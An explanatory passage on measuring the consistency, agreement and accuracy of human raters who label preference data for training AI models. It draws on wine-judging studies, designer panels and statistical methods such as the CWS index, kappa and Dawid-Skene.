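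The Fair once required its judges to pass a qualification exam, but later dropped it. Pucilowski (2019), the Fair's longtime chief judge, writes in *Observations on Wine Judging* that the exam tested only consistency and could not show whether someone was a good judge, if anything could. After eight to ten years of testing, Pucilowski concluded about wine judges in general that "you are NOT that consistent".

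### The Australian tasters

Gawel and Godden (2008) reached a more favourable result in *Evaluation of the consistency of wine quality assessments from expert wine tasters*. They analysed scores from 571 people who had taken an advanced wine assessment course over 15 years, three quarters of them winemakers. The tasters knew the course was evaluating them, but not which wines in a large flight were duplicates. They scored overall quality on a 20-point scale and could decide how much weight to give each component of quality.

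Two thirds of the tasters gave red wines scores that significantly predicted their own second scores, and half did so for white wines. Most also gave different wines clearly different scores, so their consistency didn't come from scoring everything near the middle of the scale. A taster who scored every wine two points higher the second time would still count as reliable by this measure, which is the right standard for preference labels because a constant shift doesn't affect them.

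Combining the scores of three tasters improved consistency for red wines, and less clearly for whites. Averaging helps because independent errors partly cancel out, but it doesn't reduce errors that all the tasters share. If three tasters make independent errors of similar size, the typical error of their average is about 58% of one taster's error.

Gawel and Godden suggest that the tasters were more consistent on reds because they could see the colour. The depth of a red wine's colour tends to correlate with its flavour and other good characteristics, so tasters may have used it as a cue to quality. If so, some of their consistency came from the colour, and a winemaker could mislead them by deepening it without improving the taste.

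Consistency on one kind of item may also not carry over to another. *Evaluating the value of replicate tastings of a given wine* describes a test in which members of a wine economists' association blindly tasted three glasses of one wine, then five other wines of the same grape. With Sauvignon Blanc, tasters who were reliable on the repeated glasses were mostly reliable on the other wines, but with Pinotage the link was minimal. A developer who tests a rater on logos should therefore be cautious about assuming that the result applies to brochures.

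This doesn't mean that wine scores are random. *Rate the Raters* (Bodington, 2021) analysed correlations between the scores that 54 judges gave to 2,811 competition wines. It could not distinguish about 10% of the judges from people assigning scores at random, but most of the other judges' scores were strongly correlated.

### The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index

Repeating an item tests consistency alone, and a rater can improve on it by making fewer distinctions. The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau therefore combined Einhorn's two demands in one number, which they introduced in *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003) as the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, or CWS:

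CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

They left open how to measure the two parts. *Criteria for performance evaluation* (Weiss, Brennan and colleagues, 2009) uses variances when the scores are numerical. Suppose two raters each score four posters twice, on separate days, with marks out of ten.

| Poster | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 2 | 5, 7 |
| 2 | 4, 5 | 6, 4 |
| 3 | 7, 7 | 5, 6 |
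| 4 | 9, 8 | 7, 5 |

Rater A's average scores for the four posters are 2, 4.5, 7 and 8.5, and the average of all eight scores is 5.5. The squared distances of the four averages from 5.5 are 12.25, 1, 2.25 and 9, which add up to 24.5. Doubling the sum, because each average comes from two scores, gives 49. Dividing that by three, one less than the number of posters, gives a discrimination of 16.3.

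The method measures inconsistency by squaring the distance between each score and the average for its poster. Rater A repeated the scores for posters 1 and 3 exactly, so they add nothing. Posters 2 and 4 add 0.5 each, for a total of 1, and dividing by four, the number of repeated posters, gives 0.25. The index is 16.3 divided by 0.25, or about 65.

Rater B's averages are 6, 5, 5.5 and 6, so B hardly distinguishes the posters. Discrimination is 0.46, inconsistency is 1.63 and the index is about 0.28.

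Someone who wrote down random numbers would typically score around 1, because their average ratings for the posters would differ only as much as expected from the variation between repeat ratings. With four posters, someone rating at random would still score above 6.6 by luck about one time in twenty. Rater A's score is far above 6.6. Rater B's score gives no sign that B can tell the posters apart, but it isn't low enough to show that B is worse than someone guessing.

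Preference labels record choices rather than scores, so a developer has to adapt the idea. The simplest way is to show a rater the same pairs twice and count how often they pick the same poster. The posters should swap sides the second time, so that a rater who always clicks left contradicts every earlier choice instead of looking perfectly consistent.

### Whether a high index goes with accuracy

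Weiss and colleagues tested the CWS index on two tasks where they could also measure accuracy directly. In one, 20 students added and multiplied numbers in their heads under time pressure, and each problem appeared twice. One of the most accurate students had index values between 3 and 41 on the six types of problem, while one of the least accurate had values between 1 and 2.4. Across all the students, the ranking by CWS correlated at 0.46 with the ranking by accuracy.

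In the other task, 12 experienced golfers putted towards a target from nine starting points. The index used only how far the ball rolled, not where the target was. Its ranking of the golfers still correlated at 0.68 with their ranking by accuracy. These correlations are moderate and come from small groups. In both tasks, comparing each person with the group's average answer predicted accuracy better than the index did.

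Mellers and colleagues studied superforecasters, people already known to be accurate because they had finished in the top 2% of large tournaments for predicting world events. The superforecasters gave numerical meanings to phrases such as "likely" and "almost impossible" in statements about politics and technology. They were at least as consistent and discriminating as ordinary forecasters and students. This suggests that accuracy, consistency and discrimination often go together, though putting numbers on phrases is very different from judging a page layout.

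Researchers studying professions where there are no known correct answers have to assume that they already know who the experts are. Weiss and colleagues cite a study in which ergonomists, who advise on safe working conditions, scored higher on the index than people from other professions when both groups judged the risk of arm injuries. But Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins, in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, found no relationship between pilots' flight experience and their index scores when they rated the danger of weather scenarios. Scores did not differ significantly between qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students. Perhaps pilots learn little about judging weather risk from flying, or perhaps the index didn't measure what they had learned. We can't tell which from the scores alone, and the same problem would arise if professional designers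 scored no higher than students.

### The rater who always prefers the longer text

A rater could score stories purely by length, giving two points to a 100-word story, four to a 200-word story, six to a 300-word story and eight to a 400-word story, and then give the same scores a week later. Inconsistency is zero, so the index has no upper limit. A careful critic who wavers by a point on two of the stories, as rater A did on two of the posters, gets about 65. A developer who hired the raters with the highest index would therefore choose the rater who scored by length over the careful critic.

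The same happens with clicks. A rater who always picks the longer story, whichever side it is on, would make the same choice however many times a pair was repeated.

Weiss and colleagues describe a high CWS index as necessary but not sufficient for good performance, and say that CWS "can be fooled" by someone who consistently responds to an irrelevant feature. They recommend choosing the right thing to measure, which takes knowledge of the field. For air traffic controllers, researchers eventually settled on how long aircraft took to cross a sector. Nobody has an equivalent for prose, and asking raters to score "quality" doesn't ensure that they respond to it.

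Failing a consistency test can be grounds for rejecting a rater, but passing it doesn't show that the rater judges quality well. Rejection still needs some care, because a rater's answers can change for reasons that aren't the rater's fault.

### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' responses into four kinds:

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference but has to click something. The idea comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave essentially random answers when a survey asked them the same political question months apart.
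- A constructed preference is one that the rater puts together on the spot from whatever comes to mind. A rater who has just read about accessibility may choose the poster with larger type, and choose differently the next day.
- A measurement artefact comes from the task, as when a rater misreads the instructions or skips half of an answer.
- A genuine preference reflects the rater's own values or taste, although it may not yet be fully settled.

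They recommend excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, improving the question when raters are constructing preferences, and repairing the task or screening the raters when the task produces artefacts. Only genuine preferences are fully suitable for training.

To tell the kinds apart, they propose repeating an item later, rewording it without changing its meaning, and changing the order of the options. Inconsistent answers to an identical item point to non-attitudes, and answers that change with the wording point to constructed preferences. They also suggest checking whether a rater takes the same position across items that involve the same value. In design, that might mean checking whether a rater who penalises cramped text on a flyer also penalises it on a menu.

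Few preference datasets allow any of these tests, because developers seldom ask a rater to judge the same output twice. Ghafouri and colleagues found two that allow some of them. In PRISM, where people score chatbot answers, the researchers compared pairs of ratings that the same person gave to identical or nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of 683 pairs, the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One rater gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which a user says "Hello" and the chatbot offers to help.

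They then classified 44 of these conflicts in which the exchange was exactly the same. They counted 57% as non-attitudes, 32% as constructed preferences, 9% as artefacts, and one case as a genuine but unsettled preference. These are shares of the conflicts, not of all the ratings. The classification also depended on the content, so a conflict about a greeting counted as a non-attitude if the greeting gave no plausible basis for a preference. It is much harder to decide whether two competent posters give any basis for one.

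The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful various requests are. When two requests meant the same thing in different words, 16.7% of the rating pairs differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to the same request in different technical terms. The analysis covered only seven pairs of requests, three of which the researchers themselves judged to be equivalent.

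### What happened when inconsistent raters were removed

Inconsistent raters can skew results even when there are many labels, although many developers assume the inconsistency averages out. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters judged the requests about 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half did. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of requests.

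This shows that the choice of raters matters, but not that the new verdicts were better. The scale could also explain part of the pattern, because someone who rates nearly every request above 90 has little room to vary and will look both severe and consistent without having distinguished much between requests. Weiss and Shanteau's index addresses this problem by putting discrimination in the numerator. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters leads to better reward models.

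They also found that age, politics, personality and similar traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency. A developer therefore can't screen raters for consistency with a questionnaire, and has to repeat some items to measure it.

These data concern harm and values, so applying them to style is an inference. Style may well be similar, since many raters have never thought about letter spacing. However, Ghafouri and colleagues concede that choosing between two concrete outputs, such as posters, can be more direct than answering an abstract question. The 18.6% figure shouldn't be applied to posters or stories without repeating the experiment on them.

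### How many repeats it takes

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) work out the statistics of repeated labels in *How Humans Help LLMs*. They assume that a rater attends properly to a share η of the items and flips a mental coin on the rest. Even an attentive rater is sometimes unsure, and δ is the probability that such a rater effectively guesses the second time. Guesses match half the time, so the probability of giving the same label twice is

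P(same label) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

If δ is 0.1, a rater who attends to everything repeats 95% of labels. One who guesses half the time repeats 72.5%, and one who always guesses repeats 50%. A developer can use these rates to calculate how many repeated pairs it takes to tell a careful rater from a careless one, with at most a 5% chance of failing the careful rater and at most a 5% chance of passing the careless one.

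| Careless rater | Labels repeated | Repeated pairs needed | Changes of mind allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses every time | 50% | 11 | 2 |
| Guesses half the time | 72.5% | 26 | 3 |
| Guesses one time in five | 86% | about 110 | 9 |

A developer can use a dozen repeated pairs to catch a rater who clicks at random, but needs more than a hundred to catch one who is only occasionally careless. For a rater who labels a thousand pairs a week, 26 repeats add less than 3% to the work.

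The usual alternative is to have an expert check a sample of the labels. Liu and colleagues calculated that, even in the best case, this would take 100 to 500 checked items per rater on three real datasets. Most pairs in those datasets were close calls, on which careful people also disagree, so a label that differs from the expert's is weak evidence of low effort. On a fourth dataset, with clearer differences, far fewer checks were enough. Liu and colleagues add that a company that could pay experts to check that many labels could have them write the labels instead, and would then need a way to assess the experts.

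The figures for repeats depend on careless raters guessing at random. A hurried rater may instead follow a quick rule, such as choosing the longer answer or the brighter image, and will then repeat nearly every label. Memory can also inflate consistency. Raters are unlikely to recognise one glass of Chardonnay among 30, but many will recognise a distinctive poster and repeat their earlier choice. Showing the poster again days later, after many others, reduces this problem, though raters may still remember a striking image.

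The calculation also treats all pairs as equally hard. Suppose that the Bradley-Terry formula describes how one rater's choices vary when a pair is repeated, so that the rater chooses a poster with a one-point advantage 73% of the time. Shown the pair twice, the rater will choose that poster both times in 53% of cases and reject it both times in 7%, and so will give the same label only about 61% of the time. With a three-point advantage, the two labels will match 91% of the time. On close pairs, a perfectly attentive rater can therefore look almost as inconsistent as someone choosing at random. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such a weak preference can be reasonable, because choosing one output in 75% of contexts is still information about the rater.

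Developers should therefore look at clear and close pairs separately. A rater who changes their mind about a legible poster and a garbled one was probably careless, but one who changes their mind about two competent posters may just find both about equally good.

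## What agreement between raters shows

A rater who always picks the longer story passes every test of consistency, so the next check is to show the same stories to a second rater working alone. If both raters make the same choices, those choices can't come from one person's quirks. They could still come from a quirk that both raters share, and every method that relies on agreement has this weakness.

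### Correcting for chance

Two raters who toss coins will choose the same poster half the time, so a raw agreement rate means little without a baseline. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, a simpler relative of the weighted kappa that Hodgson used for wine judges. If A is the share of items on which two raters agree, and B is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

kappa = (A − B) / (1 − B)

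Suppose two designers make the same choice on 70 of 100 pairs of posters, and each picks the left-hand poster half the time. Chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.4.

The correction matters more when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose the same designers check 100 posters for serious errors and each flags ten. By chance, they would both pass a poster 81% of the time and both flag it 1% of the time, so they would agree 82% of the time. Agreeing on 86 posters sounds better than agreeing on 70, but it means they flagged only three posters in common, and kappa is 0.22.

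Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Kendall's tau compares two rankings. It is the number of pairs of items that both raters put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If one designer ranks four posters P, Q, R, S and another ranks them Q, P, R, S, they agree on five of the six pairs, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

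When raters choose between two options that are equally likely to win, kappa and tau both equal twice the agreement rate minus one, so a value of 0.2 means that two raters agree on 60% of pairs.

### How far the designers in TASTE agreed

Zhu and colleagues divided their ten designers into two panels of five, one to judge how the images looked and the other to judge how well they followed the brief. Each designer's choices on a brief gave a ranking of the four images.

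| Criterion | Panel | Mean tau | Pairs on which two designers agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rendering of text | Brief | 0.224 | 61% |
| Position of elements | Brief | 0.182 | 59% |
| Overall preference | Brief | 0.163 | 58% |
| Overall preference | Looks | 0.159 | 58% |
| Mood and tone | Looks | 0.147 | 57% |
| Colours requested | Brief | 0.144 | 57% |
| Visual hierarchy | Looks | 0.128 | 56% |
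| Typographic craft | Looks | 0.119 | 56% |
| Colour harmony | Looks | 0.103 | 55% |

Agreement is higher than chance can explain on all nine criteria, but modest. Even on the criterion with the most agreement, two professionals choose differently on nearly four in ten pairs.

Agreement tends to be higher when a designer can check the image against the brief. Tau for correct text rendering, including spelling, is almost twice that for typographic craft. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the rules for lettering and layout are more settled than those for colour harmony. But designers agreed no better on whether the requested colours were present than on mood. The panels also had different members and judged different briefs, which may explain some of the difference in agreement.

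Agreement on spelling was only 61%. Designers couldn't mark a tie, so when several images had all the right words, they had to rank them by something other than spelling.

The designers also flagged anything in an image that the brief hadn't called for. Alpha for these flags was only 0.14 on one panel and 0.17 on the other, slightly lower than for the same panels' preference rankings. Most of the disagreement was about whether a departure from the brief was a minor problem or no problem. One designer found major errors in 3% of images and another in 26%. Raters agree little even on a question that sounds factual if each sets their own threshold.

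For comparison, Zhu and colleagues drew samples of the same size, with five raters and four items, from other datasets. Mean tau was 0.144 for people ranking sushi, 0.216 for people rating films and 0.302 for people ranking photo-style AI images. The professional designers averaged 0.152 over the nine design criteria, so they agreed with each other about as much as the people ranking sushi did.

This comparison suggests that the designers' verdicts are personal preferences, although agreement also depends on how much the items differ. Sea urchin and cucumber rolls are very different foods, while four strong image generators working from one brief may produce four competent flyers. Low agreement can mean that raters lack a common standard, or that the items are nearly equal by the standard they share.

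Lica World, which publishes datasets for AI-generated design, ran the study with Contra, which supplied the designers. Both companies stand to gain if developers come to value designers' labels. They have published the data, so others can repeat the analysis.

### Noise, rival camps or a weak shared order

Modest agreement among the designers could arise in three ways. They might mostly be guessing. They might share a weak sense of which image is better but also vary a lot in personal taste. Or they might fall into groups, such as minimalists and lovers of ornament, who each judge consistently but by incompatible standards. Zhu and colleagues used three tests to distinguish these explanations.

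Tau tests for guessing, because its average would be zero if everyone ranked at random. The size of the majority is another check on this. For each pair of images, they counted how many of the five designers were on the winning side. Five people choosing at random split 3–2 in 20 cases out of 32, split 4–1 in ten and are unanimous in two, so the average majority is

0.6 × 20/32 + 0.8 × 10/32 + 1 × 2/32 = 0.6875

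Zhu and colleagues' table mistakenly gives 0.625, the probability of a 3–2 split, as the average majority expected by chance. The designers' average majority was 0.741, which is about five percentage points above the correct chance value, not the twelve that the table implies. The finding still holds because the significance tests used the full distribution, which the paper's appendix gives correctly. The designers were unanimous on 17% of pairs, against 6% expected by chance.

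The remaining test looks for voting cycles. Suppose three designers rank three posters A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preference is circular even though each designer's ranking is consistent. If five raters ranked four images at random, about 21% of briefs would produce a cycle. Zhu and colleagues reason that a weak shared ranking makes cycles rarer than this and that rival camps make them more common. They found cycles in 6% to 15% of briefs, depending on the criterion. The rate was below chance for all nine criteria, significantly so for four, and they concluded that there were no camps.

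A low cycle rate doesn't by itself show that raters share one order, because a split into two camps that each agree internally would also lower the rate. A cycle needs at least three different rankings. If three minimalists all rank one way and two lovers of ornament both rank another way, the minimalists win every vote and no cycle can occur.

Comparing pairs of raters gives better evidence. Zhu and colleagues found that one designer on each panel tended to differ from everybody else. On the panel that judged looks, this designer was in the most-disagreeing pair on all five criteria. That fits a single outlier better than two camps, where some pairs would agree closely and others hardly at all, though five people are too few to show how a profession divides. Zhu and colleagues suggest giving such designers less weight or having them label again, but agreement alone can't show whether the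 outlier is the worst judge on the panel or the best.

### Designers comparing app screens

In *DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025), a larger panel of 20 designers judged the same 600 pairs of mobile app screens generated by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two designers chose the same screen 62.4% of the time, and kappa and alpha were both 0.248. When the choice also had to match in strength ("better" or "much better"), agreement fell to 38.6% and kappa to 0.114. The designers used the scale very differently. One chose the milder options for 6% of pairs and another for 99.5%.

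Agreement varied by type of screen, and was 72% for forms but 54% to 57% for camera screens, media players, login pages and terms of service. Peng and colleagues think designers have more to agree on when a layout is structured and has one clear main action. This fits the view that quality is easiest to settle when a design has a definite purpose, but login pages also have one, and agreement on them was much lower than on forms.

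Thirteen of the designers later explained their choices on 106 pairs where the vote had been 10–10 or 11–9. They often noticed the same features but valued them differently. Some liked dark screens because they looked premium, while others trusted light ones. A page with few options appealed to designers who wanted calm, but others thought it lacked functions.

These differences seem to last. Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, split the briefs randomly into halves and measured how much each person stressed readability over visual polish in each half. The two measures had a median correlation of 0.92. The median for light versus dark colours was only 0.53, based on about seven people. The earlier paper also found that a model tuned on one designer's labels predicted that designer's choices better than a model trained on 20 times as many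 pooled labels. Much of the disagreement therefore reflects stable personal taste, which a majority vote discards.

The two papers describe the raters differently. The 2025 paper calls them professional designers with at least a year's experience. The 2026 paper reports the same numbers of people, pairs and labels, and the same agreement rates, but describes a group that ranged from students with one introductory course to people with design-related jobs. If both papers use the same data and the later description is correct, the 62.4% figure doesn't measure agreement among professionals.

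### Agreement as the measure of creativity

Some psychologists treat agreement among experts as the measure of quality. The best-known example is the Consensual Assessment Technique, which Teresa Amabile published in 1982. She defined a product as creative to the extent that suitable judges independently agree that it is.

An experimenter asks people to make the same kind of thing, such as a paper collage or a short poem. Judges with experience in the field then score the results for creativity, which the experimenter doesn't define for them. They don't confer, each sees the works in a different random order, and they compare the works with one another instead of with an ideal. They also score other qualities, such as technical skill, so that the experimenter can check whether they judge creativity separately. If the judges agree well enough, their average creativity score is the measure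 of each work's creativity.

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) cites Amabile for the finding that expert readers agree closely when they rank prose and poetry. Fein, Russo and colleagues take this as a sign that creative writing has a quality that a model can learn, even if nobody can define it.

The contrast with the low figures for design is partly a matter of statistics. Researchers who use Amabile's technique usually report the reliability of the whole panel's average, meaning how well it would match the average of another panel of the same kind. This rises with the number of judges. If any two judges' scores correlate at only 0.3, the average of ten judges has a reliability of

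10 × 0.3 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 0.81

A panel can therefore look very reliable even when its members often disagree. Agreement also depends on how much the works differ in quality, and amateurs' collages probably vary much more than images from four leading generators.

The main objection is that judges who work independently can still share the same tastes. Two designers may have learned from the same textbooks and magazines. If both prefer the poster with the fashionable typeface, their agreement is evidence of their training. Under Amabile's definition, the judges' agreement is what makes the work creative, so they can't both be wrong. That is acceptable for an experimenter testing whether a reward makes children's collages more or less creative by current standards, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to know whether those standards are any good.

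Training also teaches people to notice quality, as when violin pupils learn to hear when a note is flat. Agreement among raters with the same training can therefore reflect knowledge or fashion. Recruiting judges from different traditions helps to separate the two, although some fashions are worldwide.

### Estimating ability from the answers alone

Raters usually differ in ability, so a simple majority vote wastes information. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene showed how to estimate the right answers and each rater's accuracy together, without an answer key. Their method assumes that every item has a right answer and that raters make their errors independently of one another. For preference labels it works like this:

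1. Take the majority choice on each pair as the provisional answer.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy from how often they match the provisional answers.
3. Work out the answers again, giving accurate raters more weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose a rater who is right 90% of the time chooses poster A, and two raters who are each right 60% of the time choose poster B. Before anyone votes, either poster is equally likely to be better. If A is better, the probability of these three votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.144. If B is better, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.036. The probability that A is better is therefore

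0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8

The one good rater outvotes the two weak ones, and it would take six weak raters to reverse the result.

The raters' accuracies of 90% and 60% can be estimated from how often they agree with each other. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the good rater agrees with each weak one 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 58%, of the time, and the weak ones agree with each other 52% of the time. If a rater's edge is defined as twice their accuracy minus one, the good rater's edge is 0.8 and each weak rater's is 0.2. Twice the agreement rate minus one then equals the product of the two raters' edges, which is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for the good rater and a weak one, and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for the two weak ones. Three raters give three such equations, enough to solve for their three edges. But the differences in agreement are so small that it takes thousands of shared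 pairs to measure them well.

The equations have a second solution, with edges of −0.8, −0.2 and −0.2, which give the same products. The three raters would then be right 10%, 40% and 40% of the time, and their answers would show the same pattern of agreement. Dawid and Skene's method avoids this solution by starting from the majority vote, which amounts to assuming that the majority is usually right.

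On many pairs in *DesignPref*, the 20 designers evidently had no shared preference, or only a very weak one. If they had all been equally accurate and erred independently, then by the same arithmetic even a kappa as low as 0.248 would mean that each was right about 75% of the time. But in that case only about 24 of the 600 pairs should have split 10–10 or 11–9, and at least 106 did.

Researchers have added rater ability to the Bradley-Terry formula as well. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, describe two versions. Write "gap" for A's score minus B's score, and σ(gap) for the usual Bradley-Terry probability that A wins. One version, used in a method called Crowd-BT, is

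P(rater chooses A) = q × σ(gap) + (1 − q) × σ(−gap)

Here the rater forms the same preference as anyone else but reports the opposite with probability 1 − q, however obvious the choice is. That suits misclicks and carelessness. The other version is

P(rater chooses A) = σ(α × gap)

Here α is the rater's sensitivity to quality. With a gap of three points, a rater with α = 1 chooses A 95% of the time and one with α = 0.2 chooses it 65% of the time. A rater with α = 0 is guessing, and one with a negative α tends to pick the worse output. This version probably describes design expertise better, because a rater with low sensitivity makes most of their mistakes on close pairs and still gets very clear ones right.

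### When most raters share an error

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that if independent voters are each right more often than not, their majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. If 101 raters are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If they are each right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time, and adding raters lowers that figure further.

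Methods that weight raters by ability have the same weakness. Suppose three raters always choose the longer story and two critics each choose the better story 80% of the time, in a collection where length is unrelated to quality. The three always form the majority, so Dawid and Skene's procedure takes their choices as the provisional answers. It then scores the three as always right and the critics as right half the time, and gives the critics no weight. The critics agree with each other on 68% of pairs, a sign that they know something, but the procedure starts from the majority's choices and so treats the longer story as the better one.

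Pooling labels in an ordinary Bradley-Terry model carries the same risk. The derivation by Sun and colleagues holds only if raters' biases are independent draws, and they are not independent when most raters share a preference for length.

Hosseini and colleagues simulated an extreme case in which some raters were perverse, meaning that they systematically preferred the worse option. Their method learns a sensitivity for each rater, which can be negative, so it can reverse a perverse rater's labels and use them. With three reliable raters and one perverse one, it recovered the right ordering in all 200 runs. With one reliable rater and three perverse ones, it never did, because it learned the reversed ordering and classified the reliable rater as perverse. In simulations with ten raters, the method nearly always succeeded when reliable raters outnumbered perverse ones and failed when they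 were outnumbered, which Hosseini and colleagues call "a majority rule rather than a correctness guarantee".

Few raters try to pick the worse design, but raters can still agree on it if most of them like a feature that makes designs worse.

### Methods for preference data since 2025

Several recent methods apply these ideas to training language models. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies Dawid and Skene's method to the helpfulness labels in MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers by 227 raters. Each rater's score is their estimated accuracy averaged over the three possible labels (A, B or a tie), and the mean score was 0.646. Most of the lowest scores belonged to raters who had labelled very few pairs, so a low score often reflected too little data rather than poor judgement.

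The method classed 29% of the pairs as ties and dropped them, whereas simple pooling classed 12% as ties. In training, it also gave less weight to pairs on which reliable raters disagreed. The resulting models usually did better on standard tests. With one common training method, for example, the win rate on a set of hard questions rose from 43.7% to 46.6%.

Huang and colleagues also used a dataset that doesn't record who gave each label. They treated all the first-listed labels as one rater's, all the second-listed labels as another's, and so on. Training still improved in most comparisons. They argue that these stand-ins differed systematically, but when a stand-in combines several people, we can't tell which of them is an expert. Some of the benefit may simply come from relying less on disputed pairs.

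Many preference datasets have only one label for each pair, and *REALM* (2026) points out that methods which first combine several labels can't work on them. One way round this is to use the model in training as another witness. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate how likely each label is to be correct from the rater's record and the model's own current preference. Suppose a rater with an estimated reliability of 80% chooses A, but the model gives A only a 10% chance of being better. The probability that the label is correct is

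0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.31

Training then favours B, which the rater did not choose. The rater's estimated reliability also falls, because it is the average of these probabilities over all their labels.

On MultiPref, this raised one model's win rate on a test with an AI judge from 39.3% to 44.4%. In a controlled experiment, Cao and colleagues treated GPT-4o's labels as correct, added random errors, and found that the method estimated the error rates closely. But random errors are the easy case, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the method could treat the wrong labels as reliable if the starting model's preferences were badly wrong. This is a serious concern for style, because if a language model overuses some flourish and a good editor keeps marking it down, the method may classify the editor as unreliable.

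Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to judge people who label while using a chatbot. The company shows each user answers from two models, one known to be stronger. Attentive users should prefer the stronger model more often, while careless ones should choose it about half the time. But a user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time may be fully attentive, if that model gives the better answer 60% of the time. Or the stronger model may always be better, and the user may be paying attention to only a fifth of the choices and guessing on the rest. The labels are the same in both cases. Cai and Li therefore propose that engineers or language experts first label a few dozen examples to find out how often the stronger model gives the better answer. How attentive a user appears then depends on the experts' taste, so an attentive user who likes the weaker model's plainer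 prose may look careless.

### The surprisingly popular answer

All these methods favour the majority in some way. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) presents a rule that can choose the answer of an informed minority. Each person gives an answer and predicts what share of people will give each answer. The rule picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

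Suppose 60% of raters choose poster A and 40% choose poster B, but on average they predicted a split of 75% to 25%. The rule picks B because its share was higher than predicted.

To see why this could be right, suppose A is the flashier poster. Raters know roughly that a flashy poster gets 90% of the votes when it is the better design and 60% when it is only flashy. They don't know which is true of A, so their predictions fall between those figures and might average 75%. The actual vote of 60% is lower than predicted, which shows that A is only flashy. An ordinary majority vote can't distinguish the two cases, because A wins in both.

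Prelec and colleagues use the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania as an example. Most people say yes, because it is large and famous, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no and expect to be outnumbered. "No" therefore gets more votes than people predicted on average, so the rule gives the correct answer. Weighting votes by confidence doesn't work here, because people on both sides were about equally sure.

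They also tested the rule on art. Art professionals and laypeople saw 90 twentieth-century artworks and put each into one of four price ranges. They also predicted how the votes of people like themselves would divide above and below $30,000. Both groups guessed too low. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had about a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but the majority of professionals did so only about 10% of the time. Raters know that expensive works are rare, so they lean towards a low price, and a majority vote counts this shared caution once for every voter. The surprisingly popular rule in effect classed a work as expensive once about a quarter of the votes put it above $30,000. It matched the true price categories better than majority voting did for both groups. Over all 490 questions in the studies, which also covered state capitals, general knowledge and skin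 lesions, it made 21% fewer errors than majority voting.

An artwork's market price is a recorded fact, so the experiment shows that the rule can correct a shared bias about prices. It doesn't show that the rule can be used to identify the better painting, although Prelec and colleagues suggest using it for panels that judge artistic merit.

The rule needs a right answer and some voters who have evidence about it. An answer must attract more votes when it is true than when it is false, and people must have a rough idea of how the votes would divide in each case. In the general knowledge study, most predictions were close to an even split, which gave the rule little information, and it cut errors by only 14%. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) notes that the rule also assumes people don't answer strategically, for instance by giving a falsely low prediction to help their favourite win. The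 rule is harder to apply to rankings, because even four posters can be ranked in 24 orders, and few raters could predict how common each would be. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) tries to solve this problem.

For matters of taste, the hardest requirement to meet is that there be a right answer. Suppose 60% of people prefer plain posters and 40% prefer ornate ones, and neither kind is better. If people expect 75% to choose the plain poster, the rule will pick the ornate one, but only because people underestimated how many others prefer ornate posters.

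## Experts and general readers compared

When most raters may share an error, agreement can't show which of them to trust. Many developers therefore hire people with training in the field, and point out that their labels differ from the public's. This difference alone shows only that the labels depend on who gives them. Dog-show judges would rank dogs differently from ordinary owners because the judges have learned the breed standards, but meeting those standards doesn't make a dog better. To count the difference as expertise, a developer also needs reason to think the trained group is responding to quality.

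### An experiment with fifty authors

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes with 516 college-educated general readers. All but one of the writers had or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), according to a companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026).

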